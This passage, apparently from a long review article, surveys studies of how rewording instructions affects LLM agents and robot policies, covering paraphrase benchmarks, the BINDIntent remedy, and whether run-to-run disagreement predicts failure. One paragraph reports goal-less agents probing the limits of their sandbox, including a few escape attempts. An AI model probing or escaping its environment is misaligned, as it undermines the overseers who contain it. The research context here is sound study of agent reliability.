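where E stands for the average over many runs. If disagreement between two runs is 1 − k, this equals twice the wording effect. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between two tools, the effect was 0.09, so MMD² would be 0.18. With different choices of k, a tester can see whether a paraphrase changed the agent's choice of tools or only their order.

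The formula needs at least two runs with the original instruction to account for run-to-run variation, but the description of the experiments mentions only one per task.

The paper's separate test for final outputs has a related weakness. It checks whether the average similarity is exactly 1, which requires every pair of outputs to match perfectly because similarity can't exceed 1. Ordinary run-to-run variation is therefore enough to make an agent fail, even if wording has no effect.

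Raj and colleagues applied their methods to software engineering, data transformation and function calling. They found that plan-based measures were far more sensitive than success rates. They also report that agents that handled prompt changes well were systematically brittle when the task's environment changed, which is roughly the reverse of the Princeton result.

Differences in the strength of the changes probably explain much of this conflict. The Princeton format test mostly renames fields and rearranges data, and its fault test rarely exposes the agent to a fault. Some changes in the Bangalore study rename variables throughout a program or translate a database's column headers. Another moves the description of a software bug into a simulated issue tracker, where the agent has to retrieve it before starting the repair. An agent that adapts correctly to this last change must make extra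 calls, so a measure of plan similarity will register a difference even if nothing went wrong.

The prompt changes in the Bangalore study also go beyond paraphrase. They include rewording, translation into another language and back, irrelevant text, and web links. In the software tasks, some versions add a time limit or an instruction to follow standard coding practices. An agent that changes its plan to meet a new time limit has followed its instructions. Neither study measures the effects of wording and environment on a common scale, so neither can show which matters more to agents in general.

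### Agents without a task

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied agents that receive no goal. The agents can list, read and write files and run Python code, under instructions such as "Do what you want." or "You have no assigned task." To test whether their results depended on that exact wording, the researchers tried two rewordings of each of those instructions in an 80-run pilot with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One rewording was "It is entirely up to you what you do."

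The main behaviors recurred under every rewording. Agents still spent most of their turns exploring and used up their full turn limit, and whether they produced files changed little. But boundary probing, in which an agent tests the limits of its environment, depended on the wording. One model's rate fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. A test with a single wording could therefore have missed this behavior almost entirely. Most boundary probing in the main study consisted of reasoning about blocked Python imports, with few attempts to escape, so the change doesn't by itself show that wording made an agent dangerous.

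Kozachek and Srivastava then repeated the comparison in simulated public-service offices with budgets, staffing tables and other records. Over 320 runs, each model kept producing the same kind of output. Llama's files were always empty or generic, and Qwen's files always agreed with the records when they had checkable content. How often each model behaved in a particular way varied much more. The share of runs in which Llama produced something ranged from 30% to 100%. In the education office, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt ("Do what you want."), 0% with one rewording and 100% with the other.

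With ten runs per rewording, a split between 0% and 100% is very unlikely to come from random variation within one batch of runs. But results can also shift between batches. When the researchers repeated an unchanged prompt with the same 15 random seeds, Llama's production rate rose from 53% to 100%, as large a shift as the rewordings had caused. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time for any one model, though Llama had the largest shift of the ten models retested. The provider may have changed how it ran the model. Testers can guard against shifts between batches by mixing original and reworded instructions within the same batch.

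These results concern the agents' habits more than their understanding. The agents had no goal and therefore no correct plan, so different actions after a rewording don't show that they misread anything. Both models were also small by current standards. Still, the pilot suggests that a general description of an agent's behavior may still apply after rewording even if the precise rates change.

### When a separate component reads the request

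Some systems don't rely entirely on the agent to interpret a request. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) studied agents that carry out a project step by step and must track which steps are finished, blocked or canceled. They compared four arrangements: the agent saw only the conversation, saw an accurate checklist as well, received a direct instruction at each turn, or acted through a gate that refused actions the project's state didn't allow.

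In one example, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user asked it, in new wording, to sort out the delivery insurance. The request included a new work order number but no instruction to redo the step. Under the project rules, the agent should have confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. With the checklist in view, it noted that the step was already done and then booked it again. The agent had matched the new wording to the right step but failed to apply the rule correctly. A tester who saw only the duplicate booking might have blamed the wording.

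Stronger control prevented most such errors. In one set of tests with a 235-billion-parameter model that didn't reason before each turn, the share of projects completed without error rose from 38% with the conversation alone to 55% with the checklist, 84% with direct instructions and 98% with the gate.

To give an instruction or enforce a rule, the system first has to decide which step the user means. A matcher does this with a separate call to the same language model, and it chose the intended step in at least 99.7% of turns. However, the requests came from scripted projects, where each was meant to refer to a known step. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the agent must recognize from free text when an action is due, showing the record worked at least as well as either instructions or the gate. A 35-billion-parameter agent did worse there when the gate enforced the matcher's judgment than when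 it had only the conversation. A gate can stop an agent from acting on a misreading, but it will block the right action if the matcher misreads a paraphrase.

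## Experiments in simulated households and with robots

Simulated households and robot benchmarks allow the most controlled tests of wording because their instructions come from templates. Researchers can change only the verb or only an object's name while keeping the rooms and the goal the same. In ALFWorld, which the agent explores through text, a program checks whether the agent has reached the goal, such as putting a book on a table, so no one has to judge whether an unusual answer is correct.

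The agent has 50 steps. At each step, it reads what it can see and a list of possible actions, then chooses an action. It must open drawers and cabinets to find out what they contain, and this affects how well it handles unfamiliar names.

### New names for household objects

ALFWorld-Para, by Kim and colleagues, contains 6,554 ALFWorld paraphrases of 29 types. Two types change only the names of the objects, nine change only the rest of the sentence, and 18 change both. The researchers tested five general-purpose models prompted to act as agents, and two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on ALFWorld tasks. Every model did worse on the paraphrases, losing between 21% and 52% of its original success rate.

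The table gives success rates for five of the models. GiGPO-7B and StraTA-7B are named after the reinforcement learning methods that produced them. The two columns for changed object names include paraphrases that also reword the action.

| Model | Trained on ALFWorld | Original | Only the action reworded | Extra word in object names | Synonyms for objects | All 29 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
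| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | no | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 54.0% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 5.9% | 29.0% |
| GiGPO-7B | yes | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| StraTA-7B | yes | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% | 62.5% |

On the original instructions, training had put GiGPO-7B 13.7 points ahead of Qwen3-14B, a model twice its size. That lead shrank to 1.7 points on the paraphrases. The ranking of training methods also changed. PPO-7B beat GRPO-7B by 10 points on the original instructions but scored a point lower on the paraphrases.

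These averages depend on the mix of paraphrases. Ten of the 29 types contain object synonyms, and those ten account for about 29 of the 34 points that GiGPO-7B lost. On the other 19 types, GiGPO-7B averages 88% and Qwen3-14B averages 75%. GiGPO-7B therefore keeps nearly all of its lead over Qwen3-14B as long as people use the object names from its training.

### Whether hints and synonyms keep the meaning

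Among the ways of wording the action, questions and hints lowered success rates the most. One hint was "the sidetable is currently missing a book". When the object names had an extra word, as in "hardcover book", StraTA-1.5B succeeded on 58% of questions and 55% of hints, compared with up to 80% for other sentence forms.

Three annotators from the research group compared 328 paraphrases with the original instructions. A majority accepted 98.8% of them, which fell to 97.3% after a review of the split votes. The doubtful cases all involved names, such as "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg, so the annotators apparently did not object to hints.

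Within ALFWorld, that seems fair. Every message is a task and the agent can only act, so the remark about the missing book is almost certainly a request. Outside ALFWorld, the same sentence could be a complaint that somebody took the book. A customer who writes "I'm still on the premium plan" hasn't clearly asked an agent to cancel it, and cancelling it anyway would be a worse error than failing a paraphrase test. Failures on hints show how well an agent infers unstated wishes, so testers should report them separately from failures on direct requests.

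Some synonyms have a similar problem. ALFWorld-Para replaces "book" with "novel", but the household has objects labeled "book" and none labeled "novel". Someone who asks for a novel may not want a cookbook, so an agent that sees a book and keeps looking for a novel is acting sensibly, at least until it has searched the whole house.

### Recognizing a name without taking the object

Kim and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had damaged the models' vocabulary, which it might have done because the training instructions always used the same names as the household. They showed each model all 82 labels in ALFWorld and asked which one a synonym referred to, asking about each of 111 synonyms in five ways. The 7B models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, and training made almost no difference. The few synonyms they missed under all five questions were mostly odd, such as "range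 eye" for a stove burner.

Each instruction names two things, an object and a place or lamp. If a model recognizes each name 78% of the time and its errors are independent, it should recognize both about 61% of the time. GiGPO-7B completed only 12% of the tasks with synonyms, so gaps in vocabulary can't explain most of its failures.

The researchers then looked at the steps where the target object was in view. Trained agents took the object in more than 90% of these steps when the instruction used its original name, but in only 20 to 56% when it used a synonym. This measure counts steps, not whole runs, so an agent that takes the object at the second opportunity scores 50%. Even so, the agents were clearly slower to take the object when the instruction used a synonym.

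Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent not having seen every object in the household. In the vocabulary test, the model has the complete list of labels and can pick the nearest. In the household, an agent looking for a novel may have found a book while ten drawers remain closed, and one of them could contain something labeled "novel". Training probably makes the problem worse, because it rewarded the agents for waiting until they found an exact match.

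### How BINDIntent chooses a name

Kim and colleagues propose a remedy, BINDIntent, which edits the agent's instruction during the run without changing the agent. An example request is "put a novel in the end table".

1. Before the run, a grammar parser finds the two names, "novel" and "end table".
2. After every step, the program compares "novel" with each label that the agent has seen so far. It uses word embeddings and measures distance as 1 minus their cosine. The nearest label, perhaps "book", is the best match.
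3. At first, only an exact match is eligible. The permitted distance then grows by 0.04 with each step.
4. The program estimates the probability p that an object still out of sight would be a worse match than "book". To do so, it fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to the distances of the eligible labels. If k drawers, cabinets and other places remain unexplored, the probability that "book" will stay the best match is P = pᵏ, which allows for one rival in each place.
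5. The program replaces "novel" with "book" at a random step. It sets the odds so that the probability of having made the replacement by any given step equals the highest value of P so far.

With p = 0.9, for example, P is 0.35 when ten places remain unexplored and 0.81 when two remain. The agent therefore tends to search first and settle for the book later.

BINDIntent raised GiGPO-7B's success rate on synonym paraphrases from 12.1% to 57.6%, and its average across all paraphrases from 61.8% to 77.4%. Across the trained models, success rates rose by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points on synonym paraphrases and by 7.0 to 20.6 points overall. The program adds about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

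The waiting is essential because a simpler version that always inserted the nearest visible label could, for instance, replace "mug" with "cup" before the agent had found the mug. That version reduced GiGPO-7B's success with the original object names from 89.2% to 62.5%. Asking the language model at every step to choose a label or none brought GiGPO-7B's overall average to only 65.3%.

With the original names, the method lowered success by 3 to 4 points in the three largest models, which often handled synonyms without help. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether the method can be adapted to questions and hints. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, paraphrases lowered scores by 10 to 20%, again mainly because of synonyms, and BINDIntent recovered only 2 to 3 points overall.

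BINDIntent also relies on the object being somewhere in the house. After 25 steps, the permitted distance reaches 25 × 0.04 = 1, which admits even words with no measurable similarity. Once no unexplored places remain, k is 0 and P is 1. If the house had no book, the program would eventually put the name of another object in the instruction. This error can't happen in ALFWorld-Para, where every name refers to something present, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that looks up customers' subscriptions.

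### Robots that turn instructions into movements

Researchers have run similar tests on robot policies, which are models that take camera images and an instruction as input and output robot arm movements. These policies don't call tools, so they aren't agents in the sense used here, but the tests isolate the effect of wording equally well. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Developers usually train a policy on ten fixed instructions from one part of LIBERO and then test it on the same ten, with identical wording.

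*LIBERO-Para*, a benchmark from the laboratory that made ALFWorld-Para, rewords the ten instructions of LIBERO-Goal, varying the description of the action and the name of the object separately. The model page *Pi 0.5 — LIBERO-Goal (expert-only)* lists 4,092 paraphrases in 43 combinations. Li and colleagues report that seven policies lost between 22 and 52 percentage points on these paraphrases. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter from 98.2% to 46.3%.

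Changes to object names again seem to cause most of the drop in performance. The policy OpenVLA-OFT lost 33 points on LIBERO-Para, but only 10 when Li and colleagues tested it on the same ten tasks with paraphrases that kept every object name. The two sets of paraphrases also differ in other ways, so names may not explain the entire gap.

Newer policies have the same weakness to varying degrees. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six released policies whose average success rates on ordinary LIBERO tasks differed by less than 2 points. On LIBERO-Para, their scores ranged from about 51% to 82%. Only three of the six results meet the paper's own standard for strict comparison, but those three still differed by up to 23 points.

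### Voting over several wordings

Rewording an instruction several times and combining the resulting movements could in principle protect a robot from a phrasing it handles badly. Language models often answer more accurately when they produce several answers and take a vote, and Li and colleagues tested the equivalent for robots. At each step, the policy generates a movement for each of several wordings, and the robot carries out the one with the smallest total distance to the others.

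The table shows how often an older policy, OpenVLA, succeeded on LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot must pick up the correct one of two black bowls.

| What the policy receives | Success |
|---|---|
| the training instruction | 85.6% |
| one paraphrase | 47.6% |
| the training instruction and three paraphrases, with a vote | 68.8% |
| three paraphrases, with a vote | 53.2% |
| three paraphrases, choosing the most confident movement | 57.6% |
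| one paraphrase four times with random variation, with a vote | 58.0% |

Li and colleagues explain the failure by writing the movement for wording k as

Aₖ = a* + bₖ + εₖ,

where a* is a correct movement, bₖ is the constant error that this wording causes, and εₖ is random error that averages out to zero. If the robot averages the movements for K wordings, the expected squared error is

‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖².

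The second term shrinks as K grows. The first shrinks only if the constant errors point in different directions and cancel out. Suppose every paraphrase moves the gripper 2 cm too far left, and random error has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The mean squared error is then 4 + 4 = 8 cm² for one wording and 4 + 1 = 5 cm² after averaging four. Adding more wordings can't bring it below 4 cm². The actual experiment selects one movement instead of averaging, but the candidates all have the same bias.

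Disagreement between paraphrases might still serve as a warning of failure. Li and colleagues measured it for OpenVLA-OFT on 500 runs with a distracting mug on the table, of which 51 failed. They compared only runs that were still in progress, because failed runs continue until the time limit, so their length alone reveals the outcome. At each of the first seven planning steps, a failed run showed more disagreement than a successful one with a probability of about 0.6, where 0.5 would be chance. The signal is weak, but three other warning signs were no better than chance that early.

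### Robots that ignore their instructions

A policy can also pass a paraphrase test because the scene alone tells it what to do. Li and colleagues use their wrong-instruction control to measure how often this happens. They define the language share as

(success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction.

OpenVLA succeeded on 85.6% of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks with the correct instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its language share, the fraction of its success that depended on the instruction, was 97%. OpenVLA-OFT's share on LIBERO-Object was 2%, because it fetched the task's original item 96% of the time even when the instruction named another. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT's share was 100%.

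When instructions were paraphrased, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10 points on the Goal part of LIBERO. It lost no more than 3 points on any other part, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. An overall average would make the policy look robust, but much of that robustness comes from tasks in which it barely needs the instruction.

Training on varied wording was much more effective than voting. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA about an hour of further training on its original demonstrations, replacing the ten instructions with 210 paraphrases. Its success rate with a paraphrase rose from 47.6% to 83.6%, and was equally high on phrasings left out of the training. The same amount of training with the original instructions produced a success rate of only 50.8%. The improved policy still almost always failed when given the wrong instruction, so it was still using the instructions. These gains are much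 larger than those from training on perturbed tool-use data, where paraphrases hadn't reduced the model's performance before the training.

The training may have gone slightly too far. Human checkers judged that some of the paraphrases changed the task, yet the improved policy scored only 2 points lower on those than on the original instructions. Either the checkers were too strict or the policy had learned to overlook differences that matter.

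### Replacing one internal feature

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) investigated where in a policy paraphrases cause problems. They mainly studied VLA-Adapter, in which a language model processes the instruction and a separate action module turns the result into movements.

The first test was whether a paraphrase still pointed the policy toward the right task. For each paraphrase, the planned movement was compared with the movements for all ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct instruction 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, a larger policy with much broader training. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

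The researchers then ran an original instruction and its paraphrase under identical conditions. Just before the last block of the action module, they replaced the language model's output for the paraphrase with its output for the original. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the movements the two instructions produced and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%.

Yin and Zhang conclude that the language model preserves the paraphrase's meaning and that the action module mishandles it. The replacement alone doesn't prove this, because it inserts the output for the original instruction and so would also work if the paraphrase's output had lost all information about the task. It does show that nearly all of the harm from rewording passes through that one feature.

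A further experiment supports their conclusion better. They used eight of the tasks to estimate 32 directions in which rewording shifts the language model's output, then removed those directions from the output for the other two tasks. The difference in movements fell by almost half, while removing 32 random directions had no such effect. In 20 test runs, the success rate rose from 55% to 90%. This procedure gives the policy no information about the correct task, so that information must already have been present.

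The proposed remedy is to process the instruction with a separate, fixed text model, T5, and retrain the action module to use its output. This raised VLA-Adapter's success on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 70.9% without any paraphrases in training. Adding T5 while keeping the original route for the instruction raised it only to 47.3%. π0.5 improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%, which suggests that its broad training had already solved much of the problem.

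### Counting the steps in a written plan

Some robots use a large language model to write a plan and a smaller policy to carry out each step. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compares two such planners, its own and the earlier RoboClaw. Both used GPT-5.4 and started from the same camera image. The table shows how many subtasks each planner wrote for three wordings of four household tasks.

| Task | RoboClaw | MobiAgent |
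|---|---|---|
| turn on a radio | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| throw away three soda cans | 6, 12, 3 | 12, 12, 12 |
| stack two boxes in the garage | 4, 2, 2 | 10, 9, 10 |
| bring two bottles of beer and close the fridge | 5, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 10 |

Liu and colleagues treat a steady count as a sign of robustness, and by that measure MobiAgent does better. It must build its plans from a fixed catalog of short skills, such as "pick up" and "place", whereas RoboClaw writes free text and can divide the work in any way.

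In RoboClaw's published plans for the soda cans, however, the rewording didn't change what the robot was supposed to do. All three plans have it pick up each can, carry it to the kitchen and drop it in the bin. One plan describes this as two subtasks per can, another as four and the third as one. The split could matter to the policy that carries out each subtask, since it may not recognize long or unusual descriptions.

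In the beer task, counting steps misses a real error. The first two MobiAgent plans have seven steps each and bring only one bottle, though every wording asks for two. Liu and colleagues call the extra steps in the third, ten-step plan redundant, but it is the only one of the three that brings both bottles. It still leaves out the trip back to the fridge for the second. RoboClaw's plans include both bottles every time.

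In normal use, MobiAgent plans again after each completed step, which may correct such omissions. It completed the beer task in six of ten simulated runs. The comparison also includes only one plan per wording, so some differences may be run-to-run variation.

### How much carries over to frontier agents

These losses are weak evidence of how much the best current models would lose. The robot policies learned from ten sentences and the trained household agents from twelve templates, while frontier models have read requests worded in far more ways. The largest model in ALFWorld-Para has 24 billion parameters. Among the models not trained on the templates, the three with at least 14 billion parameters kept 41 to 58% of their success rate when synonyms replaced the object names, while the two smaller ones kept about 10%. On GAIA, where the paraphrases also contained typos, GPT-5.5 lost 6 points.

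The difficulty with unfamiliar names may still carry over to frontier agents in a milder form, because they also work with records they have only partly seen. A customer might ask to cancel "the family plan" when the billing system calls it "Home Plus", and the agent may have read only the first page of the customer's subscriptions. It must then decide whether to act on the closest name, read the next page or ask the customer.

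A tester could build this case by giving the right subscription an unexpected name and placing it on the second page, after one with a similar name. A second version should leave out the right subscription. An agent that cancels the closest match in that version makes the same mistake that BINDIntent would make in a house without books.

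## Repeated runs of one instruction, and whether disagreement predicts failure

Some studies give an agent exactly the same instruction many times. They contain no paraphrases, but they supply the baseline needed to measure any effect of wording. They also test most directly whether an agent whose plan changes from run to run is likely to be wrong.

A model can often disagree with itself when the same prompt is repeated. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to two equivalent versions of a problem, and also sent the original version twice. GPT-5's answers matched for 85.7% of the equivalent pairs and 93.7% of the identical ones, so run-to-run variation accounted for almost half of the disagreement between versions. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, matched on 57.3% and 64.8%, so more than four-fifths of its disagreements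 would probably have occurred without any change to the problem. These shares are rough because the researchers repeated only the original version. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade texts, rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than rerunning it did on all four grading tasks.

### Ten runs on each of 200 questions

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from more than one text. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. For each question, Mehta counted the different sequences of actions across the ten runs.

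| Model | Average number of sequences | Accuracy with at most two | Accuracy with four or more | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

Every model did much better on the questions it approached in only one or two ways. The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well disagreement separates failures from successes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

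Only Gemini's AUROC measures how well disagreement between plans predicts failure. For the other three models, the best warning sign was how widely the final answers were spread. Mehta chose the best warning sign for each model using the same questions that produced the scores, so the scores may be slightly too high.

An AUROC of 0.62 means many false alarms. At the published threshold, only 24% of the questions flagged for Claude were failures, and the alarm missed more than a third of Claude's failures. Gemini's alarm was more useful because 72% of the questions it flagged were failures, although it caught only 54% of Gemini's failures.

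The number of different sequences also depends on the sampling settings. Gemini repeated the same sequence in more than 99% of runs until Mehta changed a sampling setting other than temperature. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, Llama averaged 3.3 different sequences per question at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.3 at zero. Its accuracy was 82% at both temperatures. A company would therefore have to set its own threshold and recheck it whenever the settings changed.

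### How much of the gap is difficulty

Hard questions can produce both more varied plans across runs and more errors. A company that only wants to know which answers to check could still use variation in the plans as a signal, since it rarely knows in advance which requests are hard. But if difficulty explains the whole difference in error rates between requests with varied plans and those with consistent ones, variation is no further evidence that the agent misread the question.

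Mehta grouped the questions by difficulty, using the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, accuracy was still higher when plans were consistent for Gemini (by 16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude (−0.5). On the 32 questions of medium difficulty, all four models were more accurate when their plans were consistent, though some of the groups compared contained only six to ten questions. On the 36 hard questions, three models were less accurate when their plans were consistent.

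Scoring errors explain part of that reversal. The models followed at most two sequences in 61 of the 144 combinations of model and hard question, and the scorer marked 52 of those 61 wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Under more lenient scoring, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate when their plans were consistent.

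Mehta also calculated partial correlations between the number of sequences and accuracy, controlling for difficulty. They were −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Squared, these mean that the number of sequences explained about 24% of the remaining variation in Gemini's accuracy, less than 3% in GPT-5's and Llama's, and almost none in Claude's. Only Gemini's result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four models. However, the difficulty measure includes each model's own accuracy, so controlling for it may have removed some of the real relationship.

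Mehta attributes Claude's null result to a ceiling effect, because Claude was consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, which leaves little variation to explain. That is possible, but GPT-5 was almost as accurate and still showed a weak correlation. With 200 questions, the difference between Claude's correlation of 0.01 and GPT-5's of −0.16 could also be due to chance. For Claude at least, the study gives no good reason to think that varied plans signal error beyond what difficulty would predict.

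*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly by comparing runs of the same model on the same task, using 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Runs were more likely to succeed if they kept to the usual tools, meaning those that appear in more than half of all successful runs across models. The researchers interpret this link as causal, assuming that nothing else influences both tool choice and outcome. An agent that gets stuck and gives up early would violate that assumption, because its failure would cause it to skip some of the usual tools. A company would also need a record of successful runs to use the method.

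### Why filtering helped and voting didn't

Repeated runs can improve results in two ways. The agent can give the most common answer, or it can answer only when all runs agree and otherwise pass the question to a person. The second approach is called selective answering. Mehta simulated both with three runs per question.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
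|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Suppose an agent answers the same 100 questions on every run. It always gets the same 70 right and always gives the same wrong answer to another ten. On each of the other 20, it is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer. A single run gets 80 right on average, and so does a majority vote over several runs, because on the 20 uncertain questions the majority is as likely to be wrong as right.

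If the agent answers only when three runs agree, it skips three-quarters of the uncertain questions. It then answers 85 questions and gets 72.5 right on average, an accuracy of 85%. Those 85 still include all ten questions that it consistently gets wrong.

Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to early mistakes, since an agent that searches for the wrong person at step 2 may never recover. However, Loo found that combining up to 20 reasoning paths raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 models on HotpotQA by only 0.4%. Voting may do little for strong models on these questions, whether or not they work in steps.

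In 100 questions, Claude would normally get about 81 or 82 right and 18 or 19 wrong. With selective answering, it gets about 54 right and 8 wrong, and leaves 38 unanswered. This prevents 11 errors but withholds 27 correct answers. That could be worthwhile for large refunds that a person can review, but probably not for routine questions about opening hours.

HotpotQA's tools only read from a fixed set of texts, so running the agent three times does no harm. An agent that issues refunds would have to do its trial runs on a copy of the database, or stop before the first irreversible call. Three runs are also too few to guarantee an accurate rate of agreement. By Mehta's formula, the margin of error at 95% confidence is as much as 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

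Gemini gained little because the filter compares its answers but not its plans. On 61% of the questions, Gemini used at most two different sequences across ten runs, and its accuracy on those questions was 86.5%. Filtering by sequence takes ten runs instead of three, and nobody has tested the threshold on new questions, but the result suggests that some agents' uncertainty shows in their plans even when their answers agree.

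### Errors that repeat on every run

In Mehta's study, the share of questions on which an agent used at most two different action sequences across ten runs and its majority answer was wrong ranged from 5.5% for Llama to 10% for Claude. These errors are only loosely consistent, because the ten answers didn't all have to match. They made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, so a monitor that looks for varied plans would miss a larger share of errors from Claude, the steadier agent. Removing the scoring artifacts described above would lower the average across the four models from about 8% of questions to about 6%.

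Across different agents, consistency is an even poorer guide to accuracy. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 32.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another with 80.8% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.65. A low-accuracy agent can have a high consistency score because reliably failing the same tasks counts as consistent.

Coding agents make many errors of this kind. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models five times on each of 50 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A patch, the agent's change to the code, counted as working if it passed the project's own tests.

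| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five patches and no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

In one case, adding a certain kind of array to a table silently converted the array to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept it and added a warning instead, and GPT-5 made the same mistake. A company that checked only whether the agent finished its work would have missed the error. When Mehta told both models to state their understanding of the bug before editing, their success rates barely changed.

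Mehta describes the wrong patches for a bug as nearly identical. They were far more alike than patches for unrelated bugs, but that comparison is weak because any two patches for the same bug are likely to change the same files. The text of GPT-5's failed patches overlapped by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for all its patches, apparently on the same measure. The failed patches therefore share a mistake more than they share wording. A monitor that compared patch text could not have distinguished GPT-5's failures from its successes.

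Repeating a single tool call can be just as uninformative. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and tried to predict which calls were wrong. Measures of disagreement among ten samples reached an AUROC of up to 0.74 on the combined tasks, while the probability the model assigned to a single call, summed over its tokens, reached 0.76. In one failure, a model added an unwanted argument, year=1882, and all of its samples had the same meaning. The models gave their tokens an average probability of 0.97 in tool calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to general questions, so resampling a call changes little.

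Evidence conflicts on whether an agent's self-reported confidence predicts failure better than disagreement does. In Mehta's HotpotQA study, models' ratings of their own answers from 0 to 100 had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to chance, while disagreement had 0.65 to 0.74 on the same questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for two models without tools. Self-reported confidence reached 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among three extra answers. These figures are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. In four of the nine and two of the eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake, so disagreement could not have flagged it.

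### Steady tool choices and varying arguments

Yagubyan tested agents with ten tools, compared with the three actions available to HotpotQA agents. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, or 1,140 runs in total. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, but argument consistency averaged 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the search terms, date formats and message text. Argument consistency is scored as zero wherever two runs call different tools at the same step, so 0.69 somewhat overstates how much the argument values themselves varied.

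Model-task combinations with high tool-sequence similarity succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with low similarity. Yagubyan describes this as a median split, but the same percentages also appear for the top and bottom thirds, with 77% for the middle third. If the published gap leaves out the middle third, a median split would give a smaller gap. The correlation between similarity and success was 0.32, so similarity explained about a tenth of the variation in success.

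Yagubyan concludes that tool-sequence similarity can measure reliability without an answer key. But the scoring rules are partly circular. A run counts as correct only if it calls every required tool, passes suitable values for a few key arguments and ends with a complete response. An agent that sometimes replaces a required tool with another therefore loses both similarity and correctness, even if the user gets the right result.

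One task is to find Alice's email address and send her a message. The rules require a tool that looks up contacts by name, although a tool that searches all contacts would also find her. Suppose an agent uses the required tool in seven of ten runs and the other tool in three, and Alice gets the message every time. Its similarity score is 0.77 and its success rate is 70%. If it always used the required tool, both would be perfect. Differences like this would produce a link between similarity and success even if every message were delivered.

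The rules don't guarantee such a link, since an agent that used the search tool in all ten runs would have perfect similarity and a success rate of zero. Some of the variation in tools must also reflect genuine mistakes, such as never sending the email. But the study can't show how much of the 29-point gap is real. Comparing the final state of the mailbox and calendar with the user's request would be a fairer test.

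The scoring rules also affect the finding about arguments. Argument consistency had no significant correlation with success (0.12), but the rules check only a few arguments, so variation in the others could hardly affect the result. Yagubyan calls the variation benign, which is plausible for the wording of a search query but not for the end date in a cancellation.

### Ambiguous tasks and early warnings

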